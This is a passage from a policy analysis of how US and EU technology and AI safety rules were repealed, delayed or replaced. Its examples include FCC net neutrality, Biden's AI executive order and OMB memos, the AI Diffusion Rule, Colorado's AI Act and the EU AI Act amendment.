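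Griffin's reading has its own problem, because a part-by-part test could permanently bar every provision in a disapproved rule. Max Sarinsky, a regulatory lawyer, argues in *Congress Disapproved an Omnibus Rule* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) that large rules contain dozens or hundreds of provisions, including many that no member of Congress opposed or even noticed. He also reports that agencies under both parties had always compared whole rules.

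On July 31, 2026, the full Sixth Circuit vacated the panel's decision and agreed to rehear the case, and in October the judges asked both sides hard questions (Neenan, 2026, *Judges Probe Bounds of Congressional Review Act*). Brendan Carr, now the FCC's chairman, voted against the breach rule in 2023 partly because he thought the Congressional Review Act forbade it, but the FCC is defending the rule in court while it decides whether to keep it.

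Anyone applying an equal-replacement clause would likewise have to choose whether to compare whole rules or individual duties. If they compared whole rules, a replacement could drop an important duty and still look roughly equal. If they compared each duty, they would notice the omission but could also reject a sensible reorganization that left people just as safe.

### Net neutrality changes sides

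The FCC voted 3 to 2 to adopt the 2015 net neutrality rules, which took effect on June 12 of that year. A federal appeals court in Washington, DC upheld them in 2016. By 2017 the rules were too old for Congress to overturn with a disapproval resolution, so the FCC under Pai had to repeal them through a new rulemaking. It completed the repeal that December, again by a vote of 3 to 2.

The FCC repealed the bans on blocking, slowing and paid priority and relied on disclosure instead. Providers still had to disclose how they managed their networks, and after the repeal the FTC could act against a provider that broke its own promises. But a provider that openly announced it would slow some traffic would generally have broken no federal net neutrality rule.

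Senators who opposed the repeal tried to cancel it under the Congressional Review Act, which applied because a repeal is itself a rule. The Senate voted 52 to 47 in their favor in May 2018, but the House never voted. If the measure had become law, it would have restored the 2015 rules and barred the FCC from issuing substantially the same repeal again. The Act can therefore protect a safety rule from repeal by an agency, but only if both houses support the rule and either the president agrees or Congress overrides a veto.

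Because the FCC had ended the 2015 rules itself, no such bar stopped a later commission from restoring them. A new majority did so on April 25, 2024, again by 3 to 2. The restored rules were due to take effect on July 22, but the Sixth Circuit suspended them before that date and struck them down on January 2, 2025.

In 2025 the judges held unanimously that broadband is an information service, so the FCC has no power to impose net neutrality on it. Earlier courts had upheld both the 2015 classification and its reversal by deferring to the agency's reading of an unclear statute. In June 2024 the Supreme Court, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, told judges to stop deferring and decide for themselves what a statute means. The 2025 decision probably ended the FCC's reversals, because a future majority that wants the rules back will need either a new law from Congress or a court that reads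 the current one differently.

| FCC rules | Adopted | What took effect | What ended them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality | February 2015, 3–2 | All the main bans, for three years | FCC repeal, 3–2 |
| Broadband privacy | October 2016, 3–2 | One ban, for three months | Disapproval resolution |
| Net neutrality, restored | April 2024, 3–2 | Nothing | Court decision |

### What the states restored

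California passed its own net neutrality law in September 2018. The law copied the main federal bans and added limits on exempting favored services from data caps. The US Justice Department sued within hours of the governor signing it, and California agreed not to enforce the law while a related case over the federal repeal continued.

In *Mozilla v. FCC*, the maker of the Firefox browser and others challenged the 2017 repeal. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC upheld most of the repeal in October 2019 but threw out the part that barred states from adopting stricter rules. The court concluded that the FCC, having just disclaimed the authority to regulate broadband as a telecommunications service, could not use that authority to stop states from regulating. One judge dissented on this point, and the majority left open whether a particular state law might conflict with federal policy.

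California's law took effect in March 2021, after the Biden administration dropped the federal lawsuit and a judge refused an industry request to block it. Another appeals court upheld the judge's decision in January 2022. Californians had gone without these protections for two years and nine months, but the new law was at least as strict as the federal rules they had lost.

Most Americans outside California did not get an equal replacement from their state. Washington State passed a similar law, while Oregon and Vermont only restricted which internet providers their public agencies could hire. Some of California's protection did reach other states. In 2021 AT&T ended a program that exempted sponsored content from data limits, and ended it nationwide because it said it could not run the program state by state.

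On privacy, Maine came closest to restoring the federal rules. Its 2019 law requires internet providers to get consent before using or selling customers' browsing history and other personal data. Providers argued that the 2017 disapproval had overridden such laws, but a federal judge rejected that argument in 2020. California's general privacy law of 2018 also covers internet providers, but it usually lets them sell adults' data unless the customer opts out, whereas the FCC would have required them to ask first.

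The 2025 ruling against the FCC probably made state net neutrality laws safer from that agency, since it confirmed how little authority the FCC has over broadband. The federal government has since used a grant program to try to stop states from enforcing these laws, and it has used similar pressure in its attempts to override state AI laws. *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, under terms the Trump administration revised in late 2025, states that accept federal money to extend broadband must stop enforcing net neutrality rules. The restriction would last 14 years, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026).

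In November 2026, California accepted $1.4 billion in federal BEAD broadband funding, enough to connect about 270,000 people, but disputed the White House's conditions. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that state officials still wanted to enforce California's net neutrality law. If the conditions hold, the state will keep the law but be unable to enforce it.

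## The 2023 US executive order on AI and the rules made under it

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the main federal measure on AI safety, on October 30, 2023. President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He could do this with a signature, whereas the FCC had to complete a new rulemaking to repeal its net neutrality rules.

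Most of the order consisted of instructions to the government itself. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 tasks for over 50 federal bodies. Revocation canceled the instructions but did not undo what agencies had already done under them, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out. Trump therefore signed a second order, 14179, on January 23, directing officials to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under the old one (Federal Register, 2025).

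| Part of the 2023 program | Legal form | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | Order backed by a 1950 statute | The duty ended with the order |
| Quarterly reporting rule | Proposed regulation | Still only a proposal at the revocation |
| AI Safety Institute | Office in the Commerce Department | Renamed and redirected, June 2025 |
| Safeguards for agencies' own AI | White House budget office memo | Replaced, April 2025 |

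### Reports on large training runs

The order's most direct demand on private companies was a reporting requirement based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require information from industry for national defense. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports. Until the department set its own thresholds, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

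Developers had to report their training plans and how they protected a model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to behave dangerously. The order named tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software flaws, or replicate itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

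The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. That September it proposed a standing rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Each quarter, a company would notify BIS of any training run or cluster above the thresholds that was under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would still have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

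Comments closed on October 11, 2024, and BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order. The reporting duty had affected almost no one by then. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that "all or virtually all" models in use fell below the threshold for models. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could require the same reports without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps that part of the act in force.

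### The dispute over revocation

Trump had promised this repeal. The Republican platform of July 2024 called Biden's order dangerous and an obstacle to innovation. But *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), the White House order that revoked it, gave only general reasons, such as diversity programs and border policy, and none about AI. Biden's order was the 59th item, (ggg), on its list of rescissions, according to the legal database Counsel Stack.

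The administration gave its reasons three days later in Order 14179, arguing that Biden's requirements burdened AI companies, held back innovation and threatened American leadership. It also wanted AI systems free of "ideological bias". Opponents had also objected that Biden was stretching the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilizing industry, to impose a permanent duty on makers of civilian software.

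Officials who wrote the reporting rule had already answered the first complaint. In *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, said the reports would help the government understand the capabilities and security of the most advanced systems. BIS estimated that the reporting would take all the companies together about 5,000 hours a year, roughly the work of two or three full-time employees. The estimate leaves out the safety tests themselves, but the order required companies only to report test results and did not make them run any tests. These figures make the claim of a heavy burden look weak. The objection about legal authority is stronger, but it is a reason for Congress to pass a reporting law and does not show that the government could do without the information.

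### The AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in November 2023 to do much of the testing work under the order. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Members of Congress introduced bills to establish the institute by statute, but none became law.

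On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that standards would no longer limit innovators. The center kept the voluntary agreements and the testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Its new tasks were to assess foreign AI systems for risks such as hidden back doors and to oppose burdensome regulation of American technology abroad.

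The change to the institute is hard to classify as a rollback. It removed no legal protection, because the institute never had the power to stop a release or compel a test. It did change what the staff were supposed to work on, and a clause requiring an equal replacement would not have applied to that decision.

### A voluntary substitute in 2026

On June 2, 2026, about sixteen months after the revocation, Trump signed an order that restored a small part of what he had removed. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of cyber abilities.

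According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that collects law firms' articles, the cause was a new generation of models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. The models that Biden's order had already required developers to report included those "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation".

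The 2026 order is weaker than the old duty in most respects. It covers only cyber abilities, while the 2023 order also covered biological weapons and self-replication. Companies can decline to take part, and under a separate clause nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. The 2026 order goes further in one way, because officials can examine a model themselves before release instead of reading the company's account. The AI Safety Institute already had such access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under the 2024 agreements.

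Trump had been due to sign a draft on May 21 but called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes that draft as nearly identical to the final order, but the lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), calls the final order a scaled-back version.

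People outside the government cannot easily judge how much protection the order gives. Officials finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centers assess the models independently. An equivalence test would also be difficult to judge from outside, because nobody outside the government can compare a classified standard with the rule it replaces.

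### Agencies' own use of AI

Federal agencies use AI in work such as screening benefit claims, policing and medical care. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued memo M-24-10 to control the riskier uses. Order 14179 then directed OMB to revise the memo, as Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025) notes, and OMB replaced it with memo M-25-21 on April 3, 2025. This is the clearest case of repeal and replacement among the rules made under the 2023 order, and the two memos are similar enough to compare part by part.

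| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Covered systems | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | A single "high-impact" category |
| Before use | Impact assessment, real-world testing, independent evaluation | Impact assessment with an independent review, testing |
| During use | Monitoring, staff training, human oversight | Monitoring, staff training, human oversight |
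| Discrimination | A duty to look for it, reduce it and keep checking | No separate duty, but the assessment considers civil rights |
| People affected | Notice of adverse decisions, human review, a way to opt out where practicable | Human review and a chance to appeal |
| Waivers | By an agency's chief AI officer, in writing | The same, plus an exemption for limited pilot projects |
| Deadline for safeguards | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

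OMB kept most of the scope. The new category still covers AI systems whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision with serious effects on someone's rights, safety or access to services (Jordan, 2025, *Accelerating Federal AI*). The 2025 definition omits harm to the environment, which counted as a safety effect in 2024.

OMB's 2025 memo also kept the main practices required before and during use, and Brookings reasonably describes the new guidance as similar to the old. But OMB dropped several duties that mattered to people affected by agency decisions. Suppose an agency uses software to flag benefit claims for fraud, and the software wrongly flags far more claims from one ethnic group. Under the 2024 memo, the agency had to look for that pattern and correct it, tell people when the software had contributed to a decision against them, and offer a human alternative where practicable.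 Under the 2025 memo, a claimant can still seek human review, but may not know that software was involved. Civil rights law continues to forbid the discrimination itself.

Both the 2024 memo and its revision let an official waive a practice that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical work, although Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* lists waivers among the key differences. The revision loosens the rules by exempting pilots, so an agency can try out a high-impact system on a small scale without every safeguard in place.

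The largest change may be in the timing. The old safeguards had applied for four months when OMB rescinded them. Agencies then had a year to put the new ones in place, and until they did, they could run high-impact systems without meeting either set. OMB also moved the agencies' strategies for adopting AI ahead of the safeguards. In 2024 it made the safeguards due in December and the strategies due the following March. In 2025 it asked for the strategies within 180 days, according to the National Law Review, about six months before the safeguards.

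OMB's stated aim was to speed up agencies' adoption of AI. The White House (2025) announced the memos in April 2025 and quoted Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, who blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for slow adoption. Speed may justify simpler paperwork, and one category of risky AI is easier to apply than two. But it is a poor reason to stop notifying people harmed by a decision, since notice adds little work when an agency is already writing to them about it.

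Whether M-25-21 is an equal replacement depends on how the memos are compared, the same choice that divided the judges in the data breach case. It would probably pass a comparison of whole memos on scope and main practices. It would fail a duty-by-duty comparison on discrimination checks, notice and opting out, and it would fail any test of continuity.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office, under export control law rather than his AI order. The rule would have required licenses to export certain advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies, and imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it.

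Two days before that date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would stifle innovation and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It promised a replacement but, as Baker McKenzie noted in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, did not say when the replacement would come or what it would contain.

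The replacement took eighteen months:

- BIS set August 2025 as its target for a proposal and missed it, the law firm Baker Botts reports.
- On February 26, 2026, BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review, but it withdrew the draft on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).
- On November 19, 2026, BIS published an interim final rule, one that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. It applied from the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

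Gayed (2026) reports in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. Until then, the rule had been published, but nobody enforced it.

The new rule covers less of the world. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS restored the earlier license requirements for countries of concern and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would divert chips. Qualifying companies with US headquarters are exempt in those five countries. The rule also requires licenses for chips in data centers anywhere that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) describes this as closing a route around the limits on physical shipments. The replacement may therefore be stricter on remote access in practice. But BIS describes controls only on chips and servers, so the controls on model weights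 seem to be gone.

A clause requiring an equal replacement before repeal would have prevented the May 2025 announcement if it also covered non-enforcement. But it might then have kept a badly designed rule in force for a year and a half. Chipmakers and several allied governments had objected to the rule's country tiers. A court or agency applying the clause would also have had to decide whether tighter control of remote access made up for looser control elsewhere.

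### How much the legal form explains

Executive Order 14110 was revoked at the first change of president. The measures made under it lasted a little longer because each had to be undone separately. M-24-10 stayed in force for 73 days after the revocation, and the AI Safety Institute kept its name and mission for 134 days.

The Diffusion Rule was a binding regulation, the strongest legal form among these measures, but BIS still disabled it with an instruction to its own staff. Export control rules are largely exempt from the usual requirement to take public comments, which makes them easier to replace than most regulations. The quarterly reporting rule might not have survived even if it had been finished in late 2024, because it would have fallen within the look-back window in which the new Congress could cancel it.

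Officials were quickest to replace the measure that Congress had required, OMB's guidance on agencies' use of AI. The AI in Government Act of 2020 directs OMB to issue this guidance and update it every two years for a decade, so OMB could not lawfully have left agencies with none. The administration might have written a new memo even without the statute, because it wanted agencies to adopt AI faster. The act lists subjects the guidance must cover, including discriminatory effects, but sets no minimum level of protection, so OMB could remove some of the safeguards and still meet its duty to issue guidance.

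## Colorado's AI Act, replaced before it took effect

Colorado's AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, was a statute, so a governor could not cancel it alone the way Trump canceled Biden's order. But the legislature replaced it three days short of two years after it became law, before any company had to comply. The same senator led the original act and its replacement, and the same governor signed both.

### A law signed with reservations

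Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the state Senate, prepared the bill with Connecticut senator James Maroney, who introduced an identical bill in his state. They hoped other states or Congress would copy it. Shortly before Colorado's final votes, Connecticut's governor said he would veto his state's version, so Rodriguez had to either drop his bill or go ahead alone. TSS Colorado's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that Governor Jared Polis's administration wanted a task force instead. Rodriguez went ahead, and the bill passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7.

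Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former internet entrepreneur, signed the act on May 17, 2024. In a letter to lawmakers, he complained of a "complex compliance regime" and warned that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation. He also objected that the act covered discriminatory results even when nobody intended them. The duties would not start for more than 20 months, and he asked companies to use that time to "fine tune the provisions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Richards (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, thought the letter "sounded more like a veto". A week after the signing, trade groups sent Polis a letter thanking him for his concerns and saying that lawmakers had not addressed most of theirs (AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024)).

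The state attorney general's office, which would have to enforce the act, testified in 2024 that it had too few guardrails, though some other officials thought it too strict.

Lawmakers tried to rewrite the act twice in 2025. Rodriguez introduced a narrower version that spring, but it died in committee. In August, at a special session called mainly to repair the state budget, negotiators could not agree on how the makers and users of AI systems should share liability, so lawmakers only delayed the act. Senate Bill 25B-004 moved its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to a later update to *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (Werner, 2024). The delay gave opponents another regular session in which to change the act's duties.

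### The lawsuit and the stay

On April 9, 2026, less than twelve weeks before the new start date, Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block the act. The company argued that the discrimination provisions would violate the right to free speech by forcing developers to rework their models' outputs to suit the state's preferred viewpoints. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) lists three further claims, based on due process, equal protection and the limits on state interference with interstate commerce.

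The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. This was its first move against a state AI law under Trump's December 2025 executive order on such laws. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that department officials claimed the act promoted "ideological bias" and so threatened national and economic security. *xAI v. Weiser* (Gibson, 2026) summarizes a more specific argument that, because any system's outputs will differ somewhat between demographic groups, companies afraid of liability would adjust their systems until the differences disappeared. Balancing results by group would then become the real standard.

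That argument has some force, because the act covered unequal impact as well as unequal treatment. It also exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or "redress historical discrimination", which gave the equal protection claim a specific basis. But a gap between groups would not have been enough to prove a violation, because the act covered only "unlawful" differences and required only reasonable care. A company that followed the act's procedures would have been presumed to have taken that care.

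Attorney General Phil Weiser agreed with xAI and the Justice Department to suspend enforcement before any judge had decided who was right. Chung (2026), in *Minute Order*, approved the request on April 27 "for good cause shown". The pause had no fixed end. xAI would ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order blocking the act while the case went on, only after Weiser had finished writing rules to implement the act. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that companies would be safe from investigation and penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after the court ruled on the injunction.

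Four days later, lawmakers introduced Senate Bill 26-189. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 on May 7, and the House passed it 57 to 6 on May 9. Both margins were far wider than those for the original act. Polis signed the bill on May 14.

### The two laws compared

In both laws, a developer makes or sells a system and a deployer uses it to make decisions about people. The comparison below uses two Colorado General Assembly texts, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) and the 2026 law.

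| | 2024 act | 2026 law | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Colorado residents | Residents, plus anyone a company evaluates for an opportunity in Colorado | Added |
| Decisions covered | Jobs, education, lending, housing, insurance, health care, government and legal services | The same, without legal services; housing means buying or leasing a home | Reduced |
| Systems covered | AI that assists a decision and could alter its outcome | Any computation on personal data that is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome | Part added, part reduced |
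| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None | Lost |
| Risk-management program | Required of deployers | None | Lost |
| Impact assessment | Yearly, and within 90 days of a major change | None | Lost |
| Reports of discrimination | To the attorney general within 90 days | None | Lost |
| Notice before a decision | Given directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough | Reduced |
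| Explanation of a bad outcome | Main reasons, the system's role, and the type and source of data | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days; data details on request | Deadline added, content reduced |
| Correction | A chance to correct wrong personal data | The same on request, but not for opinions, predictions or scores | Reduced |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | By a trained person able to overrule the system, if "commercially reasonable" | Quality added, availability reduced |
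| Records | Deployers keep assessments for three years after last using a system | Developers and deployers keep proof of compliance for three years | Added for developers, reduced for deployers |
| Contracts | No provision | Clauses that shift a company's own discrimination damages to its contract partner are void | Added |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only; a defense for companies that find and fix their own violations and follow a recognized risk framework | Attorney general only; 60 days to fix most violations, until 2030 | Reduced until 2030 |
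| Penalties | Those of the state's consumer protection law | The same | Kept |
| Start date | February 1, then June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Reduced |

All four duties in the rows marked "lost" would have required companies to look for discrimination or report it before anybody complained. Suppose a large landlord uses software that rejects disabled applicants unusually often. Under the 2024 act, the landlord would have had to check for that pattern every year and report it to the attorney general. A developer that learned of it would also have had to warn its other known customers. Under the 2026 law, each rejected applicant can get an explanation and ask for human review, but sees only their own case. The White House budget office had dropped a similar duty to look for discrimination when it rewrote its rules for federal agencies in 2025.

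Discrimination is still illegal in Colorado. The 2026 law confirms that people can sue developers as well as deployers under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, with each company responsible for its share of the fault. But someone has to notice a pattern of discrimination first, and the records that companies must now keep don't have to include any test for bias.

The ban on shifting damages is a real gain because, without it, a vendor could sell biased hiring software under a contract that made the employer pay for the vendor's mistakes. Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their AI contracts immediately because of the ban.

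The 2026 law ends the small-business exemption but adds few new obligations for small companies. Under the 2024 act, deployers with fewer than 50 employees could avoid three duties: the risk-management program, the impact assessment and a public statement about their systems. The 2026 law drops all three for everyone, and small companies already owed their customers notices, explanations and appeals under the 2024 act. The exemption for health care expanded. The 2024 act excused health providers and insurers covered by federal privacy law only for certain low-risk recommendations, while the 2026 law excuses them from most duties except in hiring and in decisions on financial aid for patients.

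Lawmakers also planned for very little enforcement. They gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the new law would require 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The 2024 act treated a bank as compliant if the bank's regulators imposed requirements "substantially equivalent to or more stringent than" the act's, including regular audits for discrimination. An equal-replacement clause needs the same kind of comparison, but Colorado's lawmakers applied it only to companies and not to laws that might replace the act.

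### A compromise or a retreat

The sponsors present the new law as a workable compromise. All three lead sponsors of the 2024 act also sponsored its replacement, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad support from both parties. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that lawmakers shifted from regulating the technology to regulating its real-world outcomes. The opposite reading is that lawmakers gutted the old act by dropping its duties to look for and prevent discrimination.

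The claim about outcomes is hard to reconcile with the two texts. The 2024 act required companies to prevent discriminatory results, and Polis objected to it for that reason. The 2026 law mostly regulates procedure, specifying what a company must tell a person and when it must provide human review. Those rights help someone who has lost a loan or a job to a scoring error, but they do much less about a system that makes the same error against thousands of people, so in that respect the new law is weaker than the 2024 act.

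The original sponsors' support is also weaker evidence of a good compromise than it looks, because by May 2026 they were choosing between a narrower law and an act that the state had promised not to enforce.

### Why the act fell

Business groups cited the cost of compliance. A company with 60 employees that used software to rank job applicants would have needed a written program and a new assessment every year. Legislators had only forecasts of that cost, and this was still true in October 2026, when Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that the state had published no estimate of what its new rules would cost.

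Companies also warned that the act would drive business out of the state. Ruthie Barko of TechNet, an industry group, feared that Colorado would stand alone if Congress did not act, and Connecticut's withdrawal in 2024 made that fear more plausible. But the act applied to anyone doing business in Colorado, so a company could not escape it by moving its offices to Texas unless it also gave up its Colorado customers. The warning was more credible for start-ups, which might have chosen to begin elsewhere because of Colorado's reputation alone.

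Polis was the act's earliest and most persistent opponent. He could not repeal it himself, but on the day he signed it he told companies that he expected it to change. That gave them a reason to lobby before spending anything on compliance, and they had a long time to do so before the act was due to take effect.

The lawsuit came too late to explain why lawmakers reopened the act. They had already tried twice to rewrite it, and the agreement to pause enforcement mentioned that they might replace it, according to Law360's *X. AI LLC v. Weiser* (2026). But the stay probably affected the bargaining. Until April 27, anyone who wanted to keep the 2024 act could block a deal and wait for its duties to begin on June 30. After April 27, blocking a deal would have preserved only an unenforced act.

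Federal pressure is the hardest cause to isolate, because the Justice Department and the companies were attacking the same duty. Lawmakers removed that duty within three weeks of the department's intervention. They may have been yielding to federal pressure or giving Polis and the industry what both had wanted since 2024, and the timing fits both explanations equally well. If lawmakers hoped to satisfy the federal government, they only partly succeeded. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that a federal proposal in July still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

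On this evidence, the governor and the industry best explain why lawmakers changed the act. The lawsuit helps explain why they agreed in May 2026 after failing twice in 2025.

### What has happened since

The new law requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review by January 1, 2027. Weiser's department published an interim draft on October 6, 2026 and held a hearing on October 26. The draft keeps the January start date, but the department promises in a cover letter that Weiser will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

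Neither side likes this arrangement. Crenshaw objects that the promise does not bind the attorney general and gives companies nothing definite to plan around. Crenshaw wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. Technology and banking groups made similar complaints about the timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. Unlike a formal delay, which would at least be public and have an end date, the promise of leniency has no deadline and does not clearly define the violations it excuses.

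One of the remaining disputes could change how much the law covers. The law applies only when a system "materially influences" a decision, and the draft would presume this influence in some cases. Crenshaw wants a narrower presumption. If the attorney general agrees, more companies could avoid the law by arguing that their software merely assisted a human.

The 2024 act may also have been formally in force for a short time. Nearly all of the 2026 law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and read literally, that includes the section repealing the 2024 act. The 2024 act's duties would then have begun on June 30, 2026, with only the April stay preventing the state from enforcing them. Practitioners do not treat the act as having operated, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls it "never implemented". Either way, neither law has protected Coloradans in practice since June.

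xAI's case has outlived the legislature's decision to replace the act. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on October 8 that it was continuing and that enforcement remained suspended. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) had warned in May that the suit could delay the new law as well. xAI would have a weaker case against it, since the new law contains no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, though a company could still argue that mandatory notices and explanations compel speech. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1, 2027 as the date by which companies must comply.

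## The EU AI Act and its 2026 amendment

Like Colorado's legislature, EU lawmakers changed the main duties of their AI law before any company had to meet them, but they kept most of those duties and changed when they apply. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also added an equal-replacement clause to the AI Act for some products. It removed machinery from the act's direct scope without similar protection.

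The AI Act bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behavior. It also sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks. Most of its requirements concern high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers listed uses, including hiring, lending and policing, and the second covers AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and elevators. Companies that make either kind must manage its risks, examine the data they train it on, document how it works, and design it so that people can oversee it.

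The bans have applied since February 2, 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2027 for products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), a comparison of the original and proposed texts by the law firm William Fry.

### From proposal to law in eight months

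The Commission proposed the amendment on November 19, 2025, mainly because companies lacked the help they needed to comply. European standards bodies were late with harmonized standards, the technical specifications that show companies how to meet a legal requirement. Regulators presume that a company that follows them complies. National governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the act, as Niestadt notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a European Parliament briefing. Parliament and the Council accepted this reasoning and wrote that keeping the August 2026 date risked "a significant increase in implementation costs".

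The shortages were real, but the institutions that cited them had helped cause them. When a law cannot work until officials have prepared for it, their slow preparation becomes an argument for postponing it. Ministers from the governments that had to name the authorities voted on the delay in the Council. The act also required the Commission to explain by February 2, 2026 which systems count as high-risk. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) dates the Commission's draft guidelines to May 19, which was twelve days after negotiators had agreed on the delay.

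The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) estimated that the changes could save between €297 million and €433 million. The Commission published it without an impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature" and saw no policy options worth comparing. That reasoning is hard to accept for a change of start date, since lawmakers could have kept the date, or kept it and suspended the fines for a year.

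The amendment became law in just over eight months, while the AI Act had taken about three years. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal on May 7, 2026. Parliament approved it on June 16 and the Council on June 29. It took effect on July 27, six days before the duties for listed uses would have begun. Governments knew about the deadline. When Spain proposed a new banned practice, Belgium supported the aim but asked that it not delay the rest of the amendment, according to comments collected by the Council of the European Union.

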